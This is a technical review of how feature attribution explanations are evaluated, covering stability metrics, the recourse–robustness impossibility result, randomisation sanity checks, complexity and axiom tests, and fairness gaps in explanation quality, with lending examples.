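Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation should be stable because it should describe the model around an input, and it can hardly do that if it changes completely a short distance away. Yeh and colleagues object that the model itself may be sensitive to small changes, and that forcing the explanation to vary less than the model does could make it less faithful.

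Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, with different bits of noise mattering for different images. A developer looking for bugs needs to see the noise, even though it makes the explanations unstable. Someone who wants to learn about the objects needs an explanation limited to what the model uses consistently, and that explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

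The lending rule supports this view. When the guarantor overtakes the job, the gradient switches from the job to the guarantor, because a small improvement in the guarantor now raises the score and one in the job does not. The gradient is unstable here, but that isn't a flaw, since the change is correct and useful to an applicant deciding what to work on. The SHAP values hardly change, which is also correct, because both features still account for about the same share of the score.

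An explanation's instability is more clearly a fault when the explanation changes more than the model does. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. This is a good reason to compare an explanation's changes with the model's, as RRS and ROS are meant to do, although their small denominators make the comparison fragile.

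A poor score can also be a sign of a problem with the model. *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of how long patients will go before an event such as death, reports a log RIS of 3.49 for both of its versions on one sparse dataset. The paper suggests that the model may have overfitted, so that any small change to the input makes its predictions jump, and the SHAP values change too. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately chosen perturbations, also made explanations more stable. On CelebA, the correlation between the original explanation and the worst one they could find rose from 0.08 to 0.55, though the model lost some accuracy. If several attribution methods are unstable on the same model, a bank should probably check the model first.

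### Why advice cannot always be stable

Many applicants want to know what they could change to get a better decision, which researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can provide recourse and be stable on every model. Their two requirements are:

- **Recourse sensitivity.** Whenever a person can achieve a good enough result by changing their features within some realistic distance, the attribution must point in a direction that achieves it.
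- **Continuity.** The attribution must not jump when the input changes by a tiny amount.

The conflict already appears in a model with one feature, f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the score by 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone at x = −0.5 has to move left. Moving right as far as possible leads to 0.5, where the score is the same as before.
2. Someone at x = 0.5 has to move right, for the same reason.
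3. Between −0.25 and 0.25, either direction works.
4. The attribution must be negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5. If it never jumps, it has to pass through zero somewhere in between. But an attribution of zero gives no direction, and everyone in between can reach the goal, so zero is not allowed.

SmoothGrad returns 2x for this model, so its output changes continuously with x. At x = 0, however, the output is zero, which doesn't indicate a direction to someone who could succeed by moving either way. A method that always returns the nearest successful change does indicate a direction, but that direction switches abruptly at some point near the middle.

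Fokkema and colleagues also give a practical example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all assigned zero to every pixel, even though darkening the background would have got it accepted.

The theorem shows only that some models force a conflict between recourse and stability. When the goal is just to reach the preferred class, the conflict does not arise for linear models, or for any other model whose acceptable inputs form a convex region (one with no dents or holes). But adding a single squared feature to a linear model can create it. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before stability when the two conflict, and suggest giving people a set of options instead of one. An applicant could then learn that either a better job or a stronger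 guarantor would help, and a small change in the application would not have to switch the advice from one to the other.

The result matters less for attributions that only describe how a score came about, since they don't have to show how to improve it. It is a serious problem for a lender that uses the same attributions both to explain a score and to advise on improving it. A low stability score could then mean that the advice changed exactly when it needed to.

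### Kinds of stability that the tools leave out

The stability metrics in Quantus, OpenXAI and Captum nearly all keep the model fixed and make small random changes to the input. Explanations can change for other reasons:

- **Random seeds.** Repeated runs of LIME differ, and the usual metrics may count this as sensitivity to the input, as the OpenXAI results suggest.
- **Retraining.** A bank that retrains its model from a different random starting point may get almost the same predictions, but different reasons for them.
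- **Near-equivalent models.** Two models with equal accuracy can rely on different features, so an applicant's explanation may depend on which one the bank happened to choose.
- **Correlated features.** Adding a second column that nearly duplicates income can split or move the credit, although the bank has learned nothing new about the applicant.
- **Change over time.** A customer's monthly risk score may stay steady while the main reason for it keeps changing.
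- **Worst-case search.** Random perturbations can miss the changes that matter most.

Some published metrics test stability under changes other than small changes to the input. The online catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes one for correlated features. The tester removes the most important feature, retrains the model, and checks how much the ranking of the remaining features changes. A large change suggests that the model now uses redundant features in place of the one removed. But none of the eight stability metrics in Quantus is designed to test whether explanations stay stable across random seeds, after retraining or over time.

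### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, cover several of these gaps with one formula:

ERI = 1 / (1 + drift)

The Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) scores explanations by their drift, which is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanation after some ordinary change. A drift of 0 gives the top score of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. ERI has five versions, each for a different change: small noise in the input (ERI-S), redundant features (ERI-R), retraining or a later training checkpoint (ERI-M), a shift in the data (ERI-D), and the passage of time (ERI-T).

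In a test with a duplicated motion sensor, Integrated Gradients gave 0.42 to the original and 0.40 to the copy. Sengupta and colleagues treat such splitting as a failure because both columns carry the same information. This is debatable, since splitting the credit is faithful if the model takes half its signal from each column. ERI-R drops the copy's share and compares the rest with an explanation for the merged feature, so it can penalise a faithful explanation.

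Their comparison of usefulness with stability over time is more convincing. The last column shows an R² based on each explanation's top-ranked features, where 1 is best.

| Explanation | ERI-T | Usefulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Average attribution | 1.000 | 0.228 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.630 | 0.728 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.869 |

The most useful explanation was the least stable, and the perfectly stable ones had little or no use. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining ERI with a test of usefulness. But gradient times input did well in their table with an ERI-T of only 0.205, which suggests that reliability may not be necessary either.

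The main benchmark results need more caution. Sengupta and colleagues report zero drift for MCIR, a method that accounts for dependence between features, but according to a note this is true by construction. The values for two other statistical measures are not measured drifts. SHAP has a drift of −0.2885 across model checkpoints on a dataset of human movement, although drift is a distance and cannot be negative. On brain recordings, random attributions appear steadier over time than SHAP or Integrated Gradients, with a drift of 0.0042 compared with 0.0121 and 0.0236.

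ERI can also depend on the scale of the attributions. With Euclidean distance, dividing every attribution by 100 divides the drift by 100 and moves the score towards 1, even though the explanation is no steadier. Sengupta and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed similar with other distance measures, including cosine distance, which ignores scale. A distance that ignores scale is better for comparing methods whose attributions have different units.

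### SAFARI's estimate of rare failures

ERI averages over typical input changes, so it can miss rare ones that drastically alter the explanation. SAFARI uses a genetic search to find these extreme cases. A second metric from Huang and colleagues estimates how common they are, as the share of small perturbations that leave the classification correct but produce a clearly different explanation, one whose correlation with the original is below 0.4.

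Such failures can be so rare that random sampling would almost never find one. Huang and colleagues therefore use subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It finds the perturbations that change the explanation most, say the top 10%, then searches around those for the next 10%, and so on. It then multiplies the probabilities. In one MNIST test, subset simulation used 15,000 samples to estimate a failure rate of about one in 209,000. Random sampling would have needed about 11 million for the same precision.

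On 100 MNIST images, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were the most stable of the methods tested, whether measured by the worst case or by the failure rate, and gradient times input was among the least stable. OpenXAI also reports a good result for Integrated Gradients, on a very different kind of data.

Huang and colleagues also measure a failure in which a small perturbation changes the model's answer but leaves the explanation almost the same, with a correlation above 0.6. The other stability metrics exclude these cases because they hold the class fixed. In lending, an applicant could go from approved to rejected and receive nearly identical reasons. All the methods they tested did about equally well on this measure, including those that differed in ordinary stability.

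SAFARI covers worst-case search but not retraining, correlated features or change over time, because it keeps the model fixed and perturbs only the input. ERI-M covers retraining, but its definition assumes the model's parameters change only slightly. It therefore does not apply when a bank is choosing between, say, a neural network and a decision tree that are equally accurate but whose explanations differ for the same applicant.

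## Randomisation tests, complexity scores and axiom checks

Stability metrics make small changes to the input, so an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. Randomisation tests detect this problem by changing the model drastically and checking that the explanation changes too. Complexity scores measure how few features an explanation relies on, and axiom checks test whether it satisfies a mathematical rule. Most of these tests can rule out a bad method but cannot rank the methods that pass.

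### Replacing trained weights with random ones

The best-known randomisation test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A neural network's weights hold what it learned in training, so a network with random weights has learned nothing. If its explanations look the same as before, they cannot have depended on what the trained model knew. The model parameter randomisation test works as follows:

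1. Compute the attribution for an input with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values.
3. Compute the attribution again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

The similarity measure is usually a rank correlation or the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Lower similarity means a better score for the method.

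In 2018, the plain gradient passed the randomisation test, and so did GradCAM, which highlights coarse regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer. The test failed Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed. The method still failed in their own experiments, because its maps did not change when they randomised the last layer.

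Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input appeared sensitive to randomisation depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After several rounds of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But many attributions had changed sign, and the correlation of the signed values dropped to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's shape remains visible whatever the gradient is.

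Adebayo and colleagues also proposed randomising the training labels. They trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its explanations with those of the network trained on the true labels. The gradient explanations changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

### Why the similarity score cannot rank methods

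Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that ranking methods by how much their explanations change under randomisation contradicts the results of removal tests. When they replaced the highest-ranked regions of images with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

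One reason for the contradiction is noise. Two maps of random noise have a similarity close to zero, so an explanation that contains no information can get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so part of their good result may be unrelated to the model's weights.

The order in which layers are randomised also affects the result. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the layers above cannot respond to it, so a faithful explanation should give the grass almost no credit before or after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers unchanged. In one such network, Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the top and found that the class scores remained correlated with the original ones. The model had barely changed,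 so the explanations were right to stay nearly the same.

The choice of similarity measure and task also affects the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the same maps were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the test did not favour either.

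Binder and colleagues still accept the original idea that an explanation should respond to the model's parameters. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the explanation, not to compare methods that pass.

### The Smooth and Efficient versions

Quantus contains the original test and two revisions from Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

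The Smooth version reduces noise in the attributions by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the results before comparing the trained model with the randomised one. It also randomises from the bottom layer up. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 noisy copies, so the test needs about 50 times as many attributions as the original. Gradient-based methods scored worse once averaging had removed some of their noise, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Removing noise is also debatable, since the person reading the explanation sees it with the noise.

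The Efficient version drops the similarity measure and the layer-by-layer procedure. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

Efficient score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. If randomising the model raises ξ from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. This assumes that a random model should produce a less informative explanation. A noisy explanation no longer scores well automatically, because it can't become much more random.

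However, a histogram records how often each value occurs, not where it occurs. If randomisation moved every highlight to a different part of the image but kept the same mix of values, the score would be 0 even though the explanation had changed completely.

The Efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient-based methods, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was consistently best across four combinations of dataset and network, and in some of them LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked below random attributions. Hedström and colleagues designed the score to be more comparable between methods, but rankings that vary this much are a weak basis for choosing a method. A simple yes-or-no version of the test is a low bar, because the attributions from all ten methods they tested changed to some degree and so all ten would pass.

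### The random logit test

A classifier computes a separate score, or logit, for each class. The random logit test, which Quantus takes from Sixt and colleagues, compares the explanation for the original class with the explanation for another class picked at random. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the explanation for "cat" should differ from the explanation for "dog".

For most methods, the SSIM between the two explanations was between 0.4 and 0.8, but for Guided Backpropagation and most versions of LRP it was very close to 1. For one photograph, an LRP map for "Persian cat" was almost indistinguishable from the map for "King Charles spaniel".

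Sixt and colleagues traced this to the way some methods pass only positive contributions backwards. Each layer multiplies the result by a matrix with no negative entries, and after enough multiplications the result points in nearly the same direction whatever the starting values were. The last layer decides between cat and dog, but by the time its signal reaches the pixels it can change only the overall scale of the map, and software normally removes that difference by rescaling maps before displaying them. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, was the only method with modified backpropagation rules to pass.

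*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such maps, arguing that they show which input information the model uses rather than scoring the inputs. They may be useful for that, but a map that is the same for every class cannot explain why the model chose a particular class.

The test can rule out a method but should not be used to rank those that pass. Two dog breeds share a lot of evidence, so their explanations ought to overlap, yet random noise would again get the lowest similarity. The test is also unreliable for a model with two outcomes. If a bank's model gives a probability p of repaying and 1 − p of defaulting, the gradient for one outcome is the negative of the gradient for the other. Software that takes absolute values would score the two explanations as identical and wrongly fail the method.

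### Short explanations can be wrong

Complexity metrics look only at the list of attributions. Two are common, and both start from the attributions' absolute values.

**Sparseness** is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Quantus applies it to the absolute attributions, sorted from smallest to largest:

sparseness = sum over i of (2i − n − 1)·aᵢ / (n × sum of all aᵢ)

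Here aᵢ is the i-th smallest absolute attribution and n is the number of features. The score ranges from 0, when every feature has the same absolute attribution, to (n − 1)/n, when one feature has all of it, and higher scores are better.

**Entropy-based complexity** converts the absolute attributions into shares that add up to 1:

complexity = −sum over i of pᵢ·log(pᵢ), where pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (sum of all |φ|)

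The complexity score ranges from 0, when one feature has all the attribution, to log(n), when all n features have equal shares. Xplique, another explanation library with its own metrics, uses the same formula and treats lower scores as better.

Suppose a model scores applicants as 0.5·job + 0.3·guarantor + 0.2·savings and ignores whether they have a telephone. An applicant has all four, each coded as 1. Relative to a baseline of zero, the correct attribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). A faulty method gives all the credit to the telephone:

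| Metric | Better score | Correct: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | Wrong: (0, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | Higher | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | Lower | 1.03 | 0 |

The wrong attribution gets the best possible score on both complexity metrics, which are computed without running the model and so can't detect the error. A removal test would detect it, because deleting the telephone leaves the output unchanged.

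The two metrics can also give different answers about which explanation is simpler. One example is the pair (0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The first is simpler by sparseness because one feature dominates, which gives it the higher score (0.54 against 0.50), but the second is simpler by entropy because it involves only two features, which gives it the lower score (0.69 against 0.74). Hedström and colleagues caution Quantus users that a metric may not measure what its author says it does, and their example is the use of entropy to measure complexity.

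Unlike the randomisation tests, complexity metrics can rank methods, but only by conciseness, and they cannot reject any. If a model uses 20 features about equally, a correct explanation has to be long. Complexity metrics are useful for choosing between explanations that score about equally well on faithfulness.

### Completeness and input invariance

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output from the baseline:

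sum of all φᵢ = f(x) − f(baseline)

The telephone attribution passes because it adds up to 1, which is how far the applicant's score is above the baseline. It would fail a different axiom, sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey define as requiring a non-zero attribution for every feature that changes the prediction.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP provably satisfy completeness, so checking them for it mostly tests the software. A large discrepancy may mean that the program used too few steps or samples, or that the tester used a different baseline from the method's. The size of the discrepancy can help in choosing settings for one method, but not in ranking different methods. The plain gradient usually fails the check because it gives rates of change rather than contributions.

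Input invariance requires an explanation to stay the same when an arbitrary constant is added to a feature and the model is adjusted to compensate. Suppose a model returns 2x and the input is 3, so the output is 6. Adding 10 to the feature and changing the model to 2(x − 10) makes the input 13 and leaves the output at 6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, so it passes. Gradient times input fails because it goes from 6 to 26. Integrated Gradients also goes from 6 to 26 if the baseline stays at zero, but it passes if the baseline moves to 10 along with the data.

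This is another yes-or-no check, and it can reject a particular combination of method and baseline. It is fair only if the adjusted model gives the same outputs. Adding 10 to the input of an unadjusted model creates a different case, for which a different explanation may be right.

### What passing an axiom does not establish

Many people read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The paper's theorem shows that Shapley values near zero do not justify that conclusion, even though Shapley values satisfy attractive axioms.

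The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose a user guesses from one feature's attribution whether increasing the feature would raise the model's output. The guess has one probability of being right when the output would rise and another when it would fall. The theorem shows that these two probabilities, each taken for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to guessing whether the model responds to the feature at all.

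For example, if a model has one feature, the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at x = 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0).

- If f(x) = x, the attribution is 1, and increasing x raises the score.
- If f rises as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x, f(1) is again 1 and so is the attribution. But increasing x now lowers the score.
- If f rises as 2x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − 2x, the attribution is 0, although the score is falling steeply at x = 1.

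The attribution depends on the model's behaviour all the way back to the baseline, but the question is about its behaviour near the applicant. The proof extends this to many features. It keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it further away to give the attribution any desired value. This requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which is generally true of neural networks but not of linear models.

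To test whether the worst-case result applies to the models that training usually produces, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

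The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not make an attribution a reliable guide to what happens when a feature changes. It does not show that SHAP values are wrong as a division of the difference from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Changing the feature and running the model again answers that question more directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features, and a model with a known limit on how steeply its output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A bank that wants to know whether more savings would help one applicant needs far fewer runs, because it can try a few higher amounts and see what the model returns.

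## Fairness: whether explanations are equally good for different groups

A good average score can hide poor explanations for one group. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects loan applications from a man and a woman for the same irrelevant reason. If the man's explanation is accurate, a loan officer can spot the mistake and overrule the model. If the woman's explanation misleadingly points to her debts, the officer will probably let the rejection stand. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example about doctors to argue that unequal explanations can lead to unequal decisions, even when the model makes the same errors for both groups.

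### The standard calculation

Most studies of explanation fairness follow the same steps:

1. Choose a metric, such as one for faithfulness or stability, and score every person's explanation.
2. Divide the people into groups by a protected attribute, such as sex or race.
3. Average the scores within each group.
4. Compare the averages, ideally with a statistical test.

For two groups, the result is a gap:

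gap = |average score of group A − average score of group B|

The calculation adds a comparison to an existing metric, so it has all of that metric's faults. Giving every applicant the same explanation produces perfect stability for both groups and a gap of zero. Random attributions also have a gap close to zero on many metrics, because they are equally bad for everyone. A gap can even be desirable when a model relies on more features for women than for men, because faithful explanations for women then have to be longer. Dai and colleagues warn that forcing them to be equally short could make them less faithful.

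Chance also produces gaps. Suppose the explanations are equally good for 200 men and 100 women, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. The two averages will differ by about 0.01 in a typical sample, and taking the absolute value means that a difference in either direction counts as a disparity.

### OpenXAI's comparison of men and women

OpenXAI's published fairness results use PGU. This metric adds noise to the features that an explanation ranks as unimportant and measures how much the model's predicted probability changes (lower is better). Agarwal and colleagues compared scores for men and women on German Credit and Adult Income, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. With logistic regression models, several attribution methods had different average scores for men and women. The most notable differences were for gradient times input and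 SHAP on Adult Income.

Agarwal and colleagues treat a "huge difference" as evidence of unfairness, but they do not define "huge" or test whether the gaps could be due to chance. This matters most for German Credit, because its test set probably has about 300 records and women are the minority, so their average comes from fewer than 150 people.

The Adult Income result may also simply reflect differences in the methods' average PGU. Over both sexes together, the average was 0.125 for SHAP, 0.124 for gradient times input and 0.065 for the plain gradient. If PGU were 20% lower for one sex with every method, the gap would be about twice as large for SHAP as for the plain gradient, only because SHAP's scores are larger. Random attributions, which cannot favour either sex, had an average PGU of 0.130, so they would show a gap similar to SHAP's.

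### Equally faithful explanations with unequal scores

PGU can differ between groups for every explanation method if the model is more confident about one group. Suppose a bank uses logistic regression with the same coefficients for everyone, and gives each applicant those coefficients as the explanation. The explanations describe the model equally well for both groups, but PGU can still differ if the model predicts a repayment probability of about 0.98 for applicants in group A and about 0.50 for those in group B.

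Logistic regression converts its weighted sum of the features, the logit, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

The curve is steep around 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Suppose noise on the important features moves the logit up or down by 0.4, and noise on the unimportant ones moves it by 0.1. The same noise has very different effects on the probabilities:

| Measure | Better score | Group A (p = 0.98) | Group B (p = 0.50) | Group with the worse score |
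|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit change, important features | Higher | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |
| PGI | Higher | 0.008 | 0.099 | A |
| PGU | Lower | 0.002 | 0.025 | B |

Group A's explanations score about 12 times worse than group B's on PGI, which adds noise to the important features, and about 12 times better on PGU, which adds noise to the unimportant ones. Both gaps come entirely from the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also measure changes in probability, so confidence can distort them in the same way.

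The bank could avoid the problem by measuring changes in the logit, which it can calculate from the probability as log(p / (1 − p)). It could also compare only applicants with similar probabilities, or divide PGI by the sum of PGI and PGU, which gives about 0.80 for both groups in the example.

The model's confidence may well have contributed to the gaps OpenXAI reports on Adult Income. A smaller share of women than men in that dataset earn more than $50,000, so the model's probabilities for women are probably closer to 0, where the curve is also flat.

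### Dai and colleagues: 162 comparisons on tables

Dai and colleagues tested six attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and MAPLE, which, like LIME, fits a simple model around each input. They used each method to explain a logistic regression model and a neural network with three hidden layers. They compared the sexes in the German Credit and Student Performance datasets, and racial groups in COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants.

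They repeated the experiment with five random splits of each dataset. This gave five averages per group, which they compared with a Mann–Whitney U test, a test of whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. They found a significant difference in 30 of the 162 combinations, or 18.5%:

| Metric | What it measures | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth fidelity | Overlap between the top five features and the five largest coefficients | 2 of 18 |
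| Prediction gap | Change in probability after noise on features outside the top five, as in PGU | 11 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with an attribution above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | Change in the explanation after small noise | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency | Change in the explanation when the method runs again on the same input | 1 of 36 |

Integrated Gradients had significant differences in 33.3% of its combinations and SHAP in 29.6%, compared with 11.1% for LIME and 3.7% for MAPLE.

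The tests are weak evidence about any single combination. With five averages on each side, the p-value cannot fall below 0.008, however large the difference. Dai and colleagues report no correction for running 162 tests, and the simplest correction would require a p-value below about 0.0003, which none of these tests could reach. If there were no real differences, about five of the 162 tests would still be significant, so chance probably does not explain all 30 significant results. But the five splits reuse the same records, so a significant result shows that a difference recurs within one dataset, and it may not hold for new people.

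Dai and colleagues also conclude that disparities are more likely for complex models, but their counts support this only weakly. On the four metrics that apply to both kinds of model, 15 of 72 comparisons showed significant differences for neural networks, and 13 of 72 did for logistic regression. Differences between groups on the prediction-gap metric looked larger for neural networks, but so did the variation between splits.

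A disparity in fidelity does not always mean that the explanation method is creating or amplifying a problem, although they write that it does. In the confidence example, the prediction gap differs between groups A and B even though both receive the correct coefficients.

### Balagopalan and colleagues: two kinds of fidelity gap

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead treats an explanation as a small substitute model and measures its fidelity, which is how well its predictions match those of the original model. For example, LIME's linear model has a fidelity of 90% for women if it gives the same answer as the bank's model for 90% of them.

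They define two gaps:

maximum gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity of the worst-off group

mean gap between groups = average of |fidelity of group j − fidelity of group k| over all pairs of groups

Group size affects the maximum gap from average but not the gap between groups. Suppose fidelity is 95% for a majority that makes up 90% of applicants and 75% for the minority. Overall fidelity is 93%, so the maximum gap from average is 18 percentage points and the gap between groups is 20. If the two groups' fidelities are swapped, overall fidelity drops to 77% and the maximum gap from average drops to 2 points, but the gap between groups is still 20. Reporting only the maximum gap from average would make poor explanations for the majority look like a minor problem.

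Balagopalan and colleagues tested four datasets, covering income, law school students, intensive-care patients and reoffending. For each, they explained a logistic regression model and a neural network. These are the results for LIME, in percentage points:

| Dataset and groups | Model | Maximum gap from average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 2.4 |
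| Income, by sex | Neural network | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Law school, by race (five groups) | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Law school, by race (five groups) | Neural network | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care, by sex | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Intensive care, by sex | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, by race (two groups) | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reoffending, by race (two groups) | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.4 |

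With two groups, dividing the first gap by the second gives the share of the data that belongs to the group with better explanations. For the neural network on the income data, this is 6.9 / 20.6, or about one third. The group with worse explanations therefore makes up the other two thirds, so it must be men, the majority in this dataset. Balagopalan and colleagues also note that the worst explanations do not always go to the minority.

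The size of the gap also depends on the performance measure. The 20.6-point gap is the difference in how often LIME's model and the neural network fall on the same side of a 0.5 cut-off. The gap was only 3.0 points in AUROC, which measures how well LIME's scores separate the cases that the network accepts from those it rejects. Much of the larger gap may therefore come from cases close to the cut-off.

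SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because completeness makes its attributions add up to the model's output for everyone. This does not show that SHAP divides the credit equally well for both groups. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP and LIME to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable, the gaps grew.

They also tested explanations that approximate the model across the whole dataset, using sparse decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. The maximum gaps from average ranged from 0 to 13.5 points. Training LIME's local models with more weight on their own errors reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the decision trees' training data mostly did not help.

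Unequal fidelity can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while a simple imitation used to explain it approves 55% and 50%. The imitation's rate is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 5. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in this gap, 15 points here, always equals the difference between the two groups' average errors. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in those averages, so an explanation can preserve the gap and still be wrong about many individuals.

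### Dhaini and colleagues: gender in language models

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies and the first of its kind on text. It used five language models: BERT, TinyBERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa, whose developers trained it on text with gendered words changed to reduce bias. All are small by current standards, with at most 355 million parameters.

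The six attribution methods were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Integrated Gradients times input, LIME and SHAP. The seven metrics were comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the soft-masking versions of both, two measures of complexity (sparsity and the Gini index), and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

They used three sources of text:

- GECO contains pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". The model has to identify the gender, either of the whole sentence or only of its subject, which makes two datasets.
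- Stereotypes contains similar pairs, which the researchers generated with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The task is to decide whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype.
- COMPAS is the table of defendants with each row turned into text. It has 4,997 men and 1,175 women, and no matched pairs.

Dhaini and colleagues trained each model five times per dataset. They also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO to check whether the gaps came from biases in the models' earlier training data. Of the 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, attribution method, metric and training run, 3,647 (72.4%) had a significant difference between male and female inputs, and 2,761 (54.8%) had a difference the researchers call considerable.

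They call a difference "considerable" if the two averages are at least 0.2 standard deviations apart. Statisticians conventionally call a difference of 0.2 a small effect. At that size, if scores are normally distributed, a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no difference.

The share of combinations with considerable differences ranged from 49% for Integrated Gradients to 60% for Integrated Gradients times input, with LIME at 57% and SHAP at 59%. Results varied much more between datasets than between methods. The published tables show significant results in about 83% of GECO runs, but only about 51% of runs on Stereotypes and COMPAS. The overall share in these tables is about 70%, slightly below the headline figure. On the soft-masking metrics, the share fell from more than 95%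 on GECO to less than 40% on COMPAS and less than 20% on Stereotypes.

### What the 72.4% includes

GECO accounts for 2,940 of the 5,040 combinations, and in those 2,940, gender is the label the model predicts. Comparing men with women in GECO therefore also means comparing the model's two possible answers, which it may reach in different ways.

Suppose a model looks for female words and answers "male" when it finds none. Deleting "she" from a sentence changes the answer, so an explanation that highlights "she" gets a high comprehensiveness score. No explanation of a male sentence can score well, because deleting "he" or any other word leaves the answer unchanged. The scores therefore show a large gender gap, even if every explanation is as faithful as possible.

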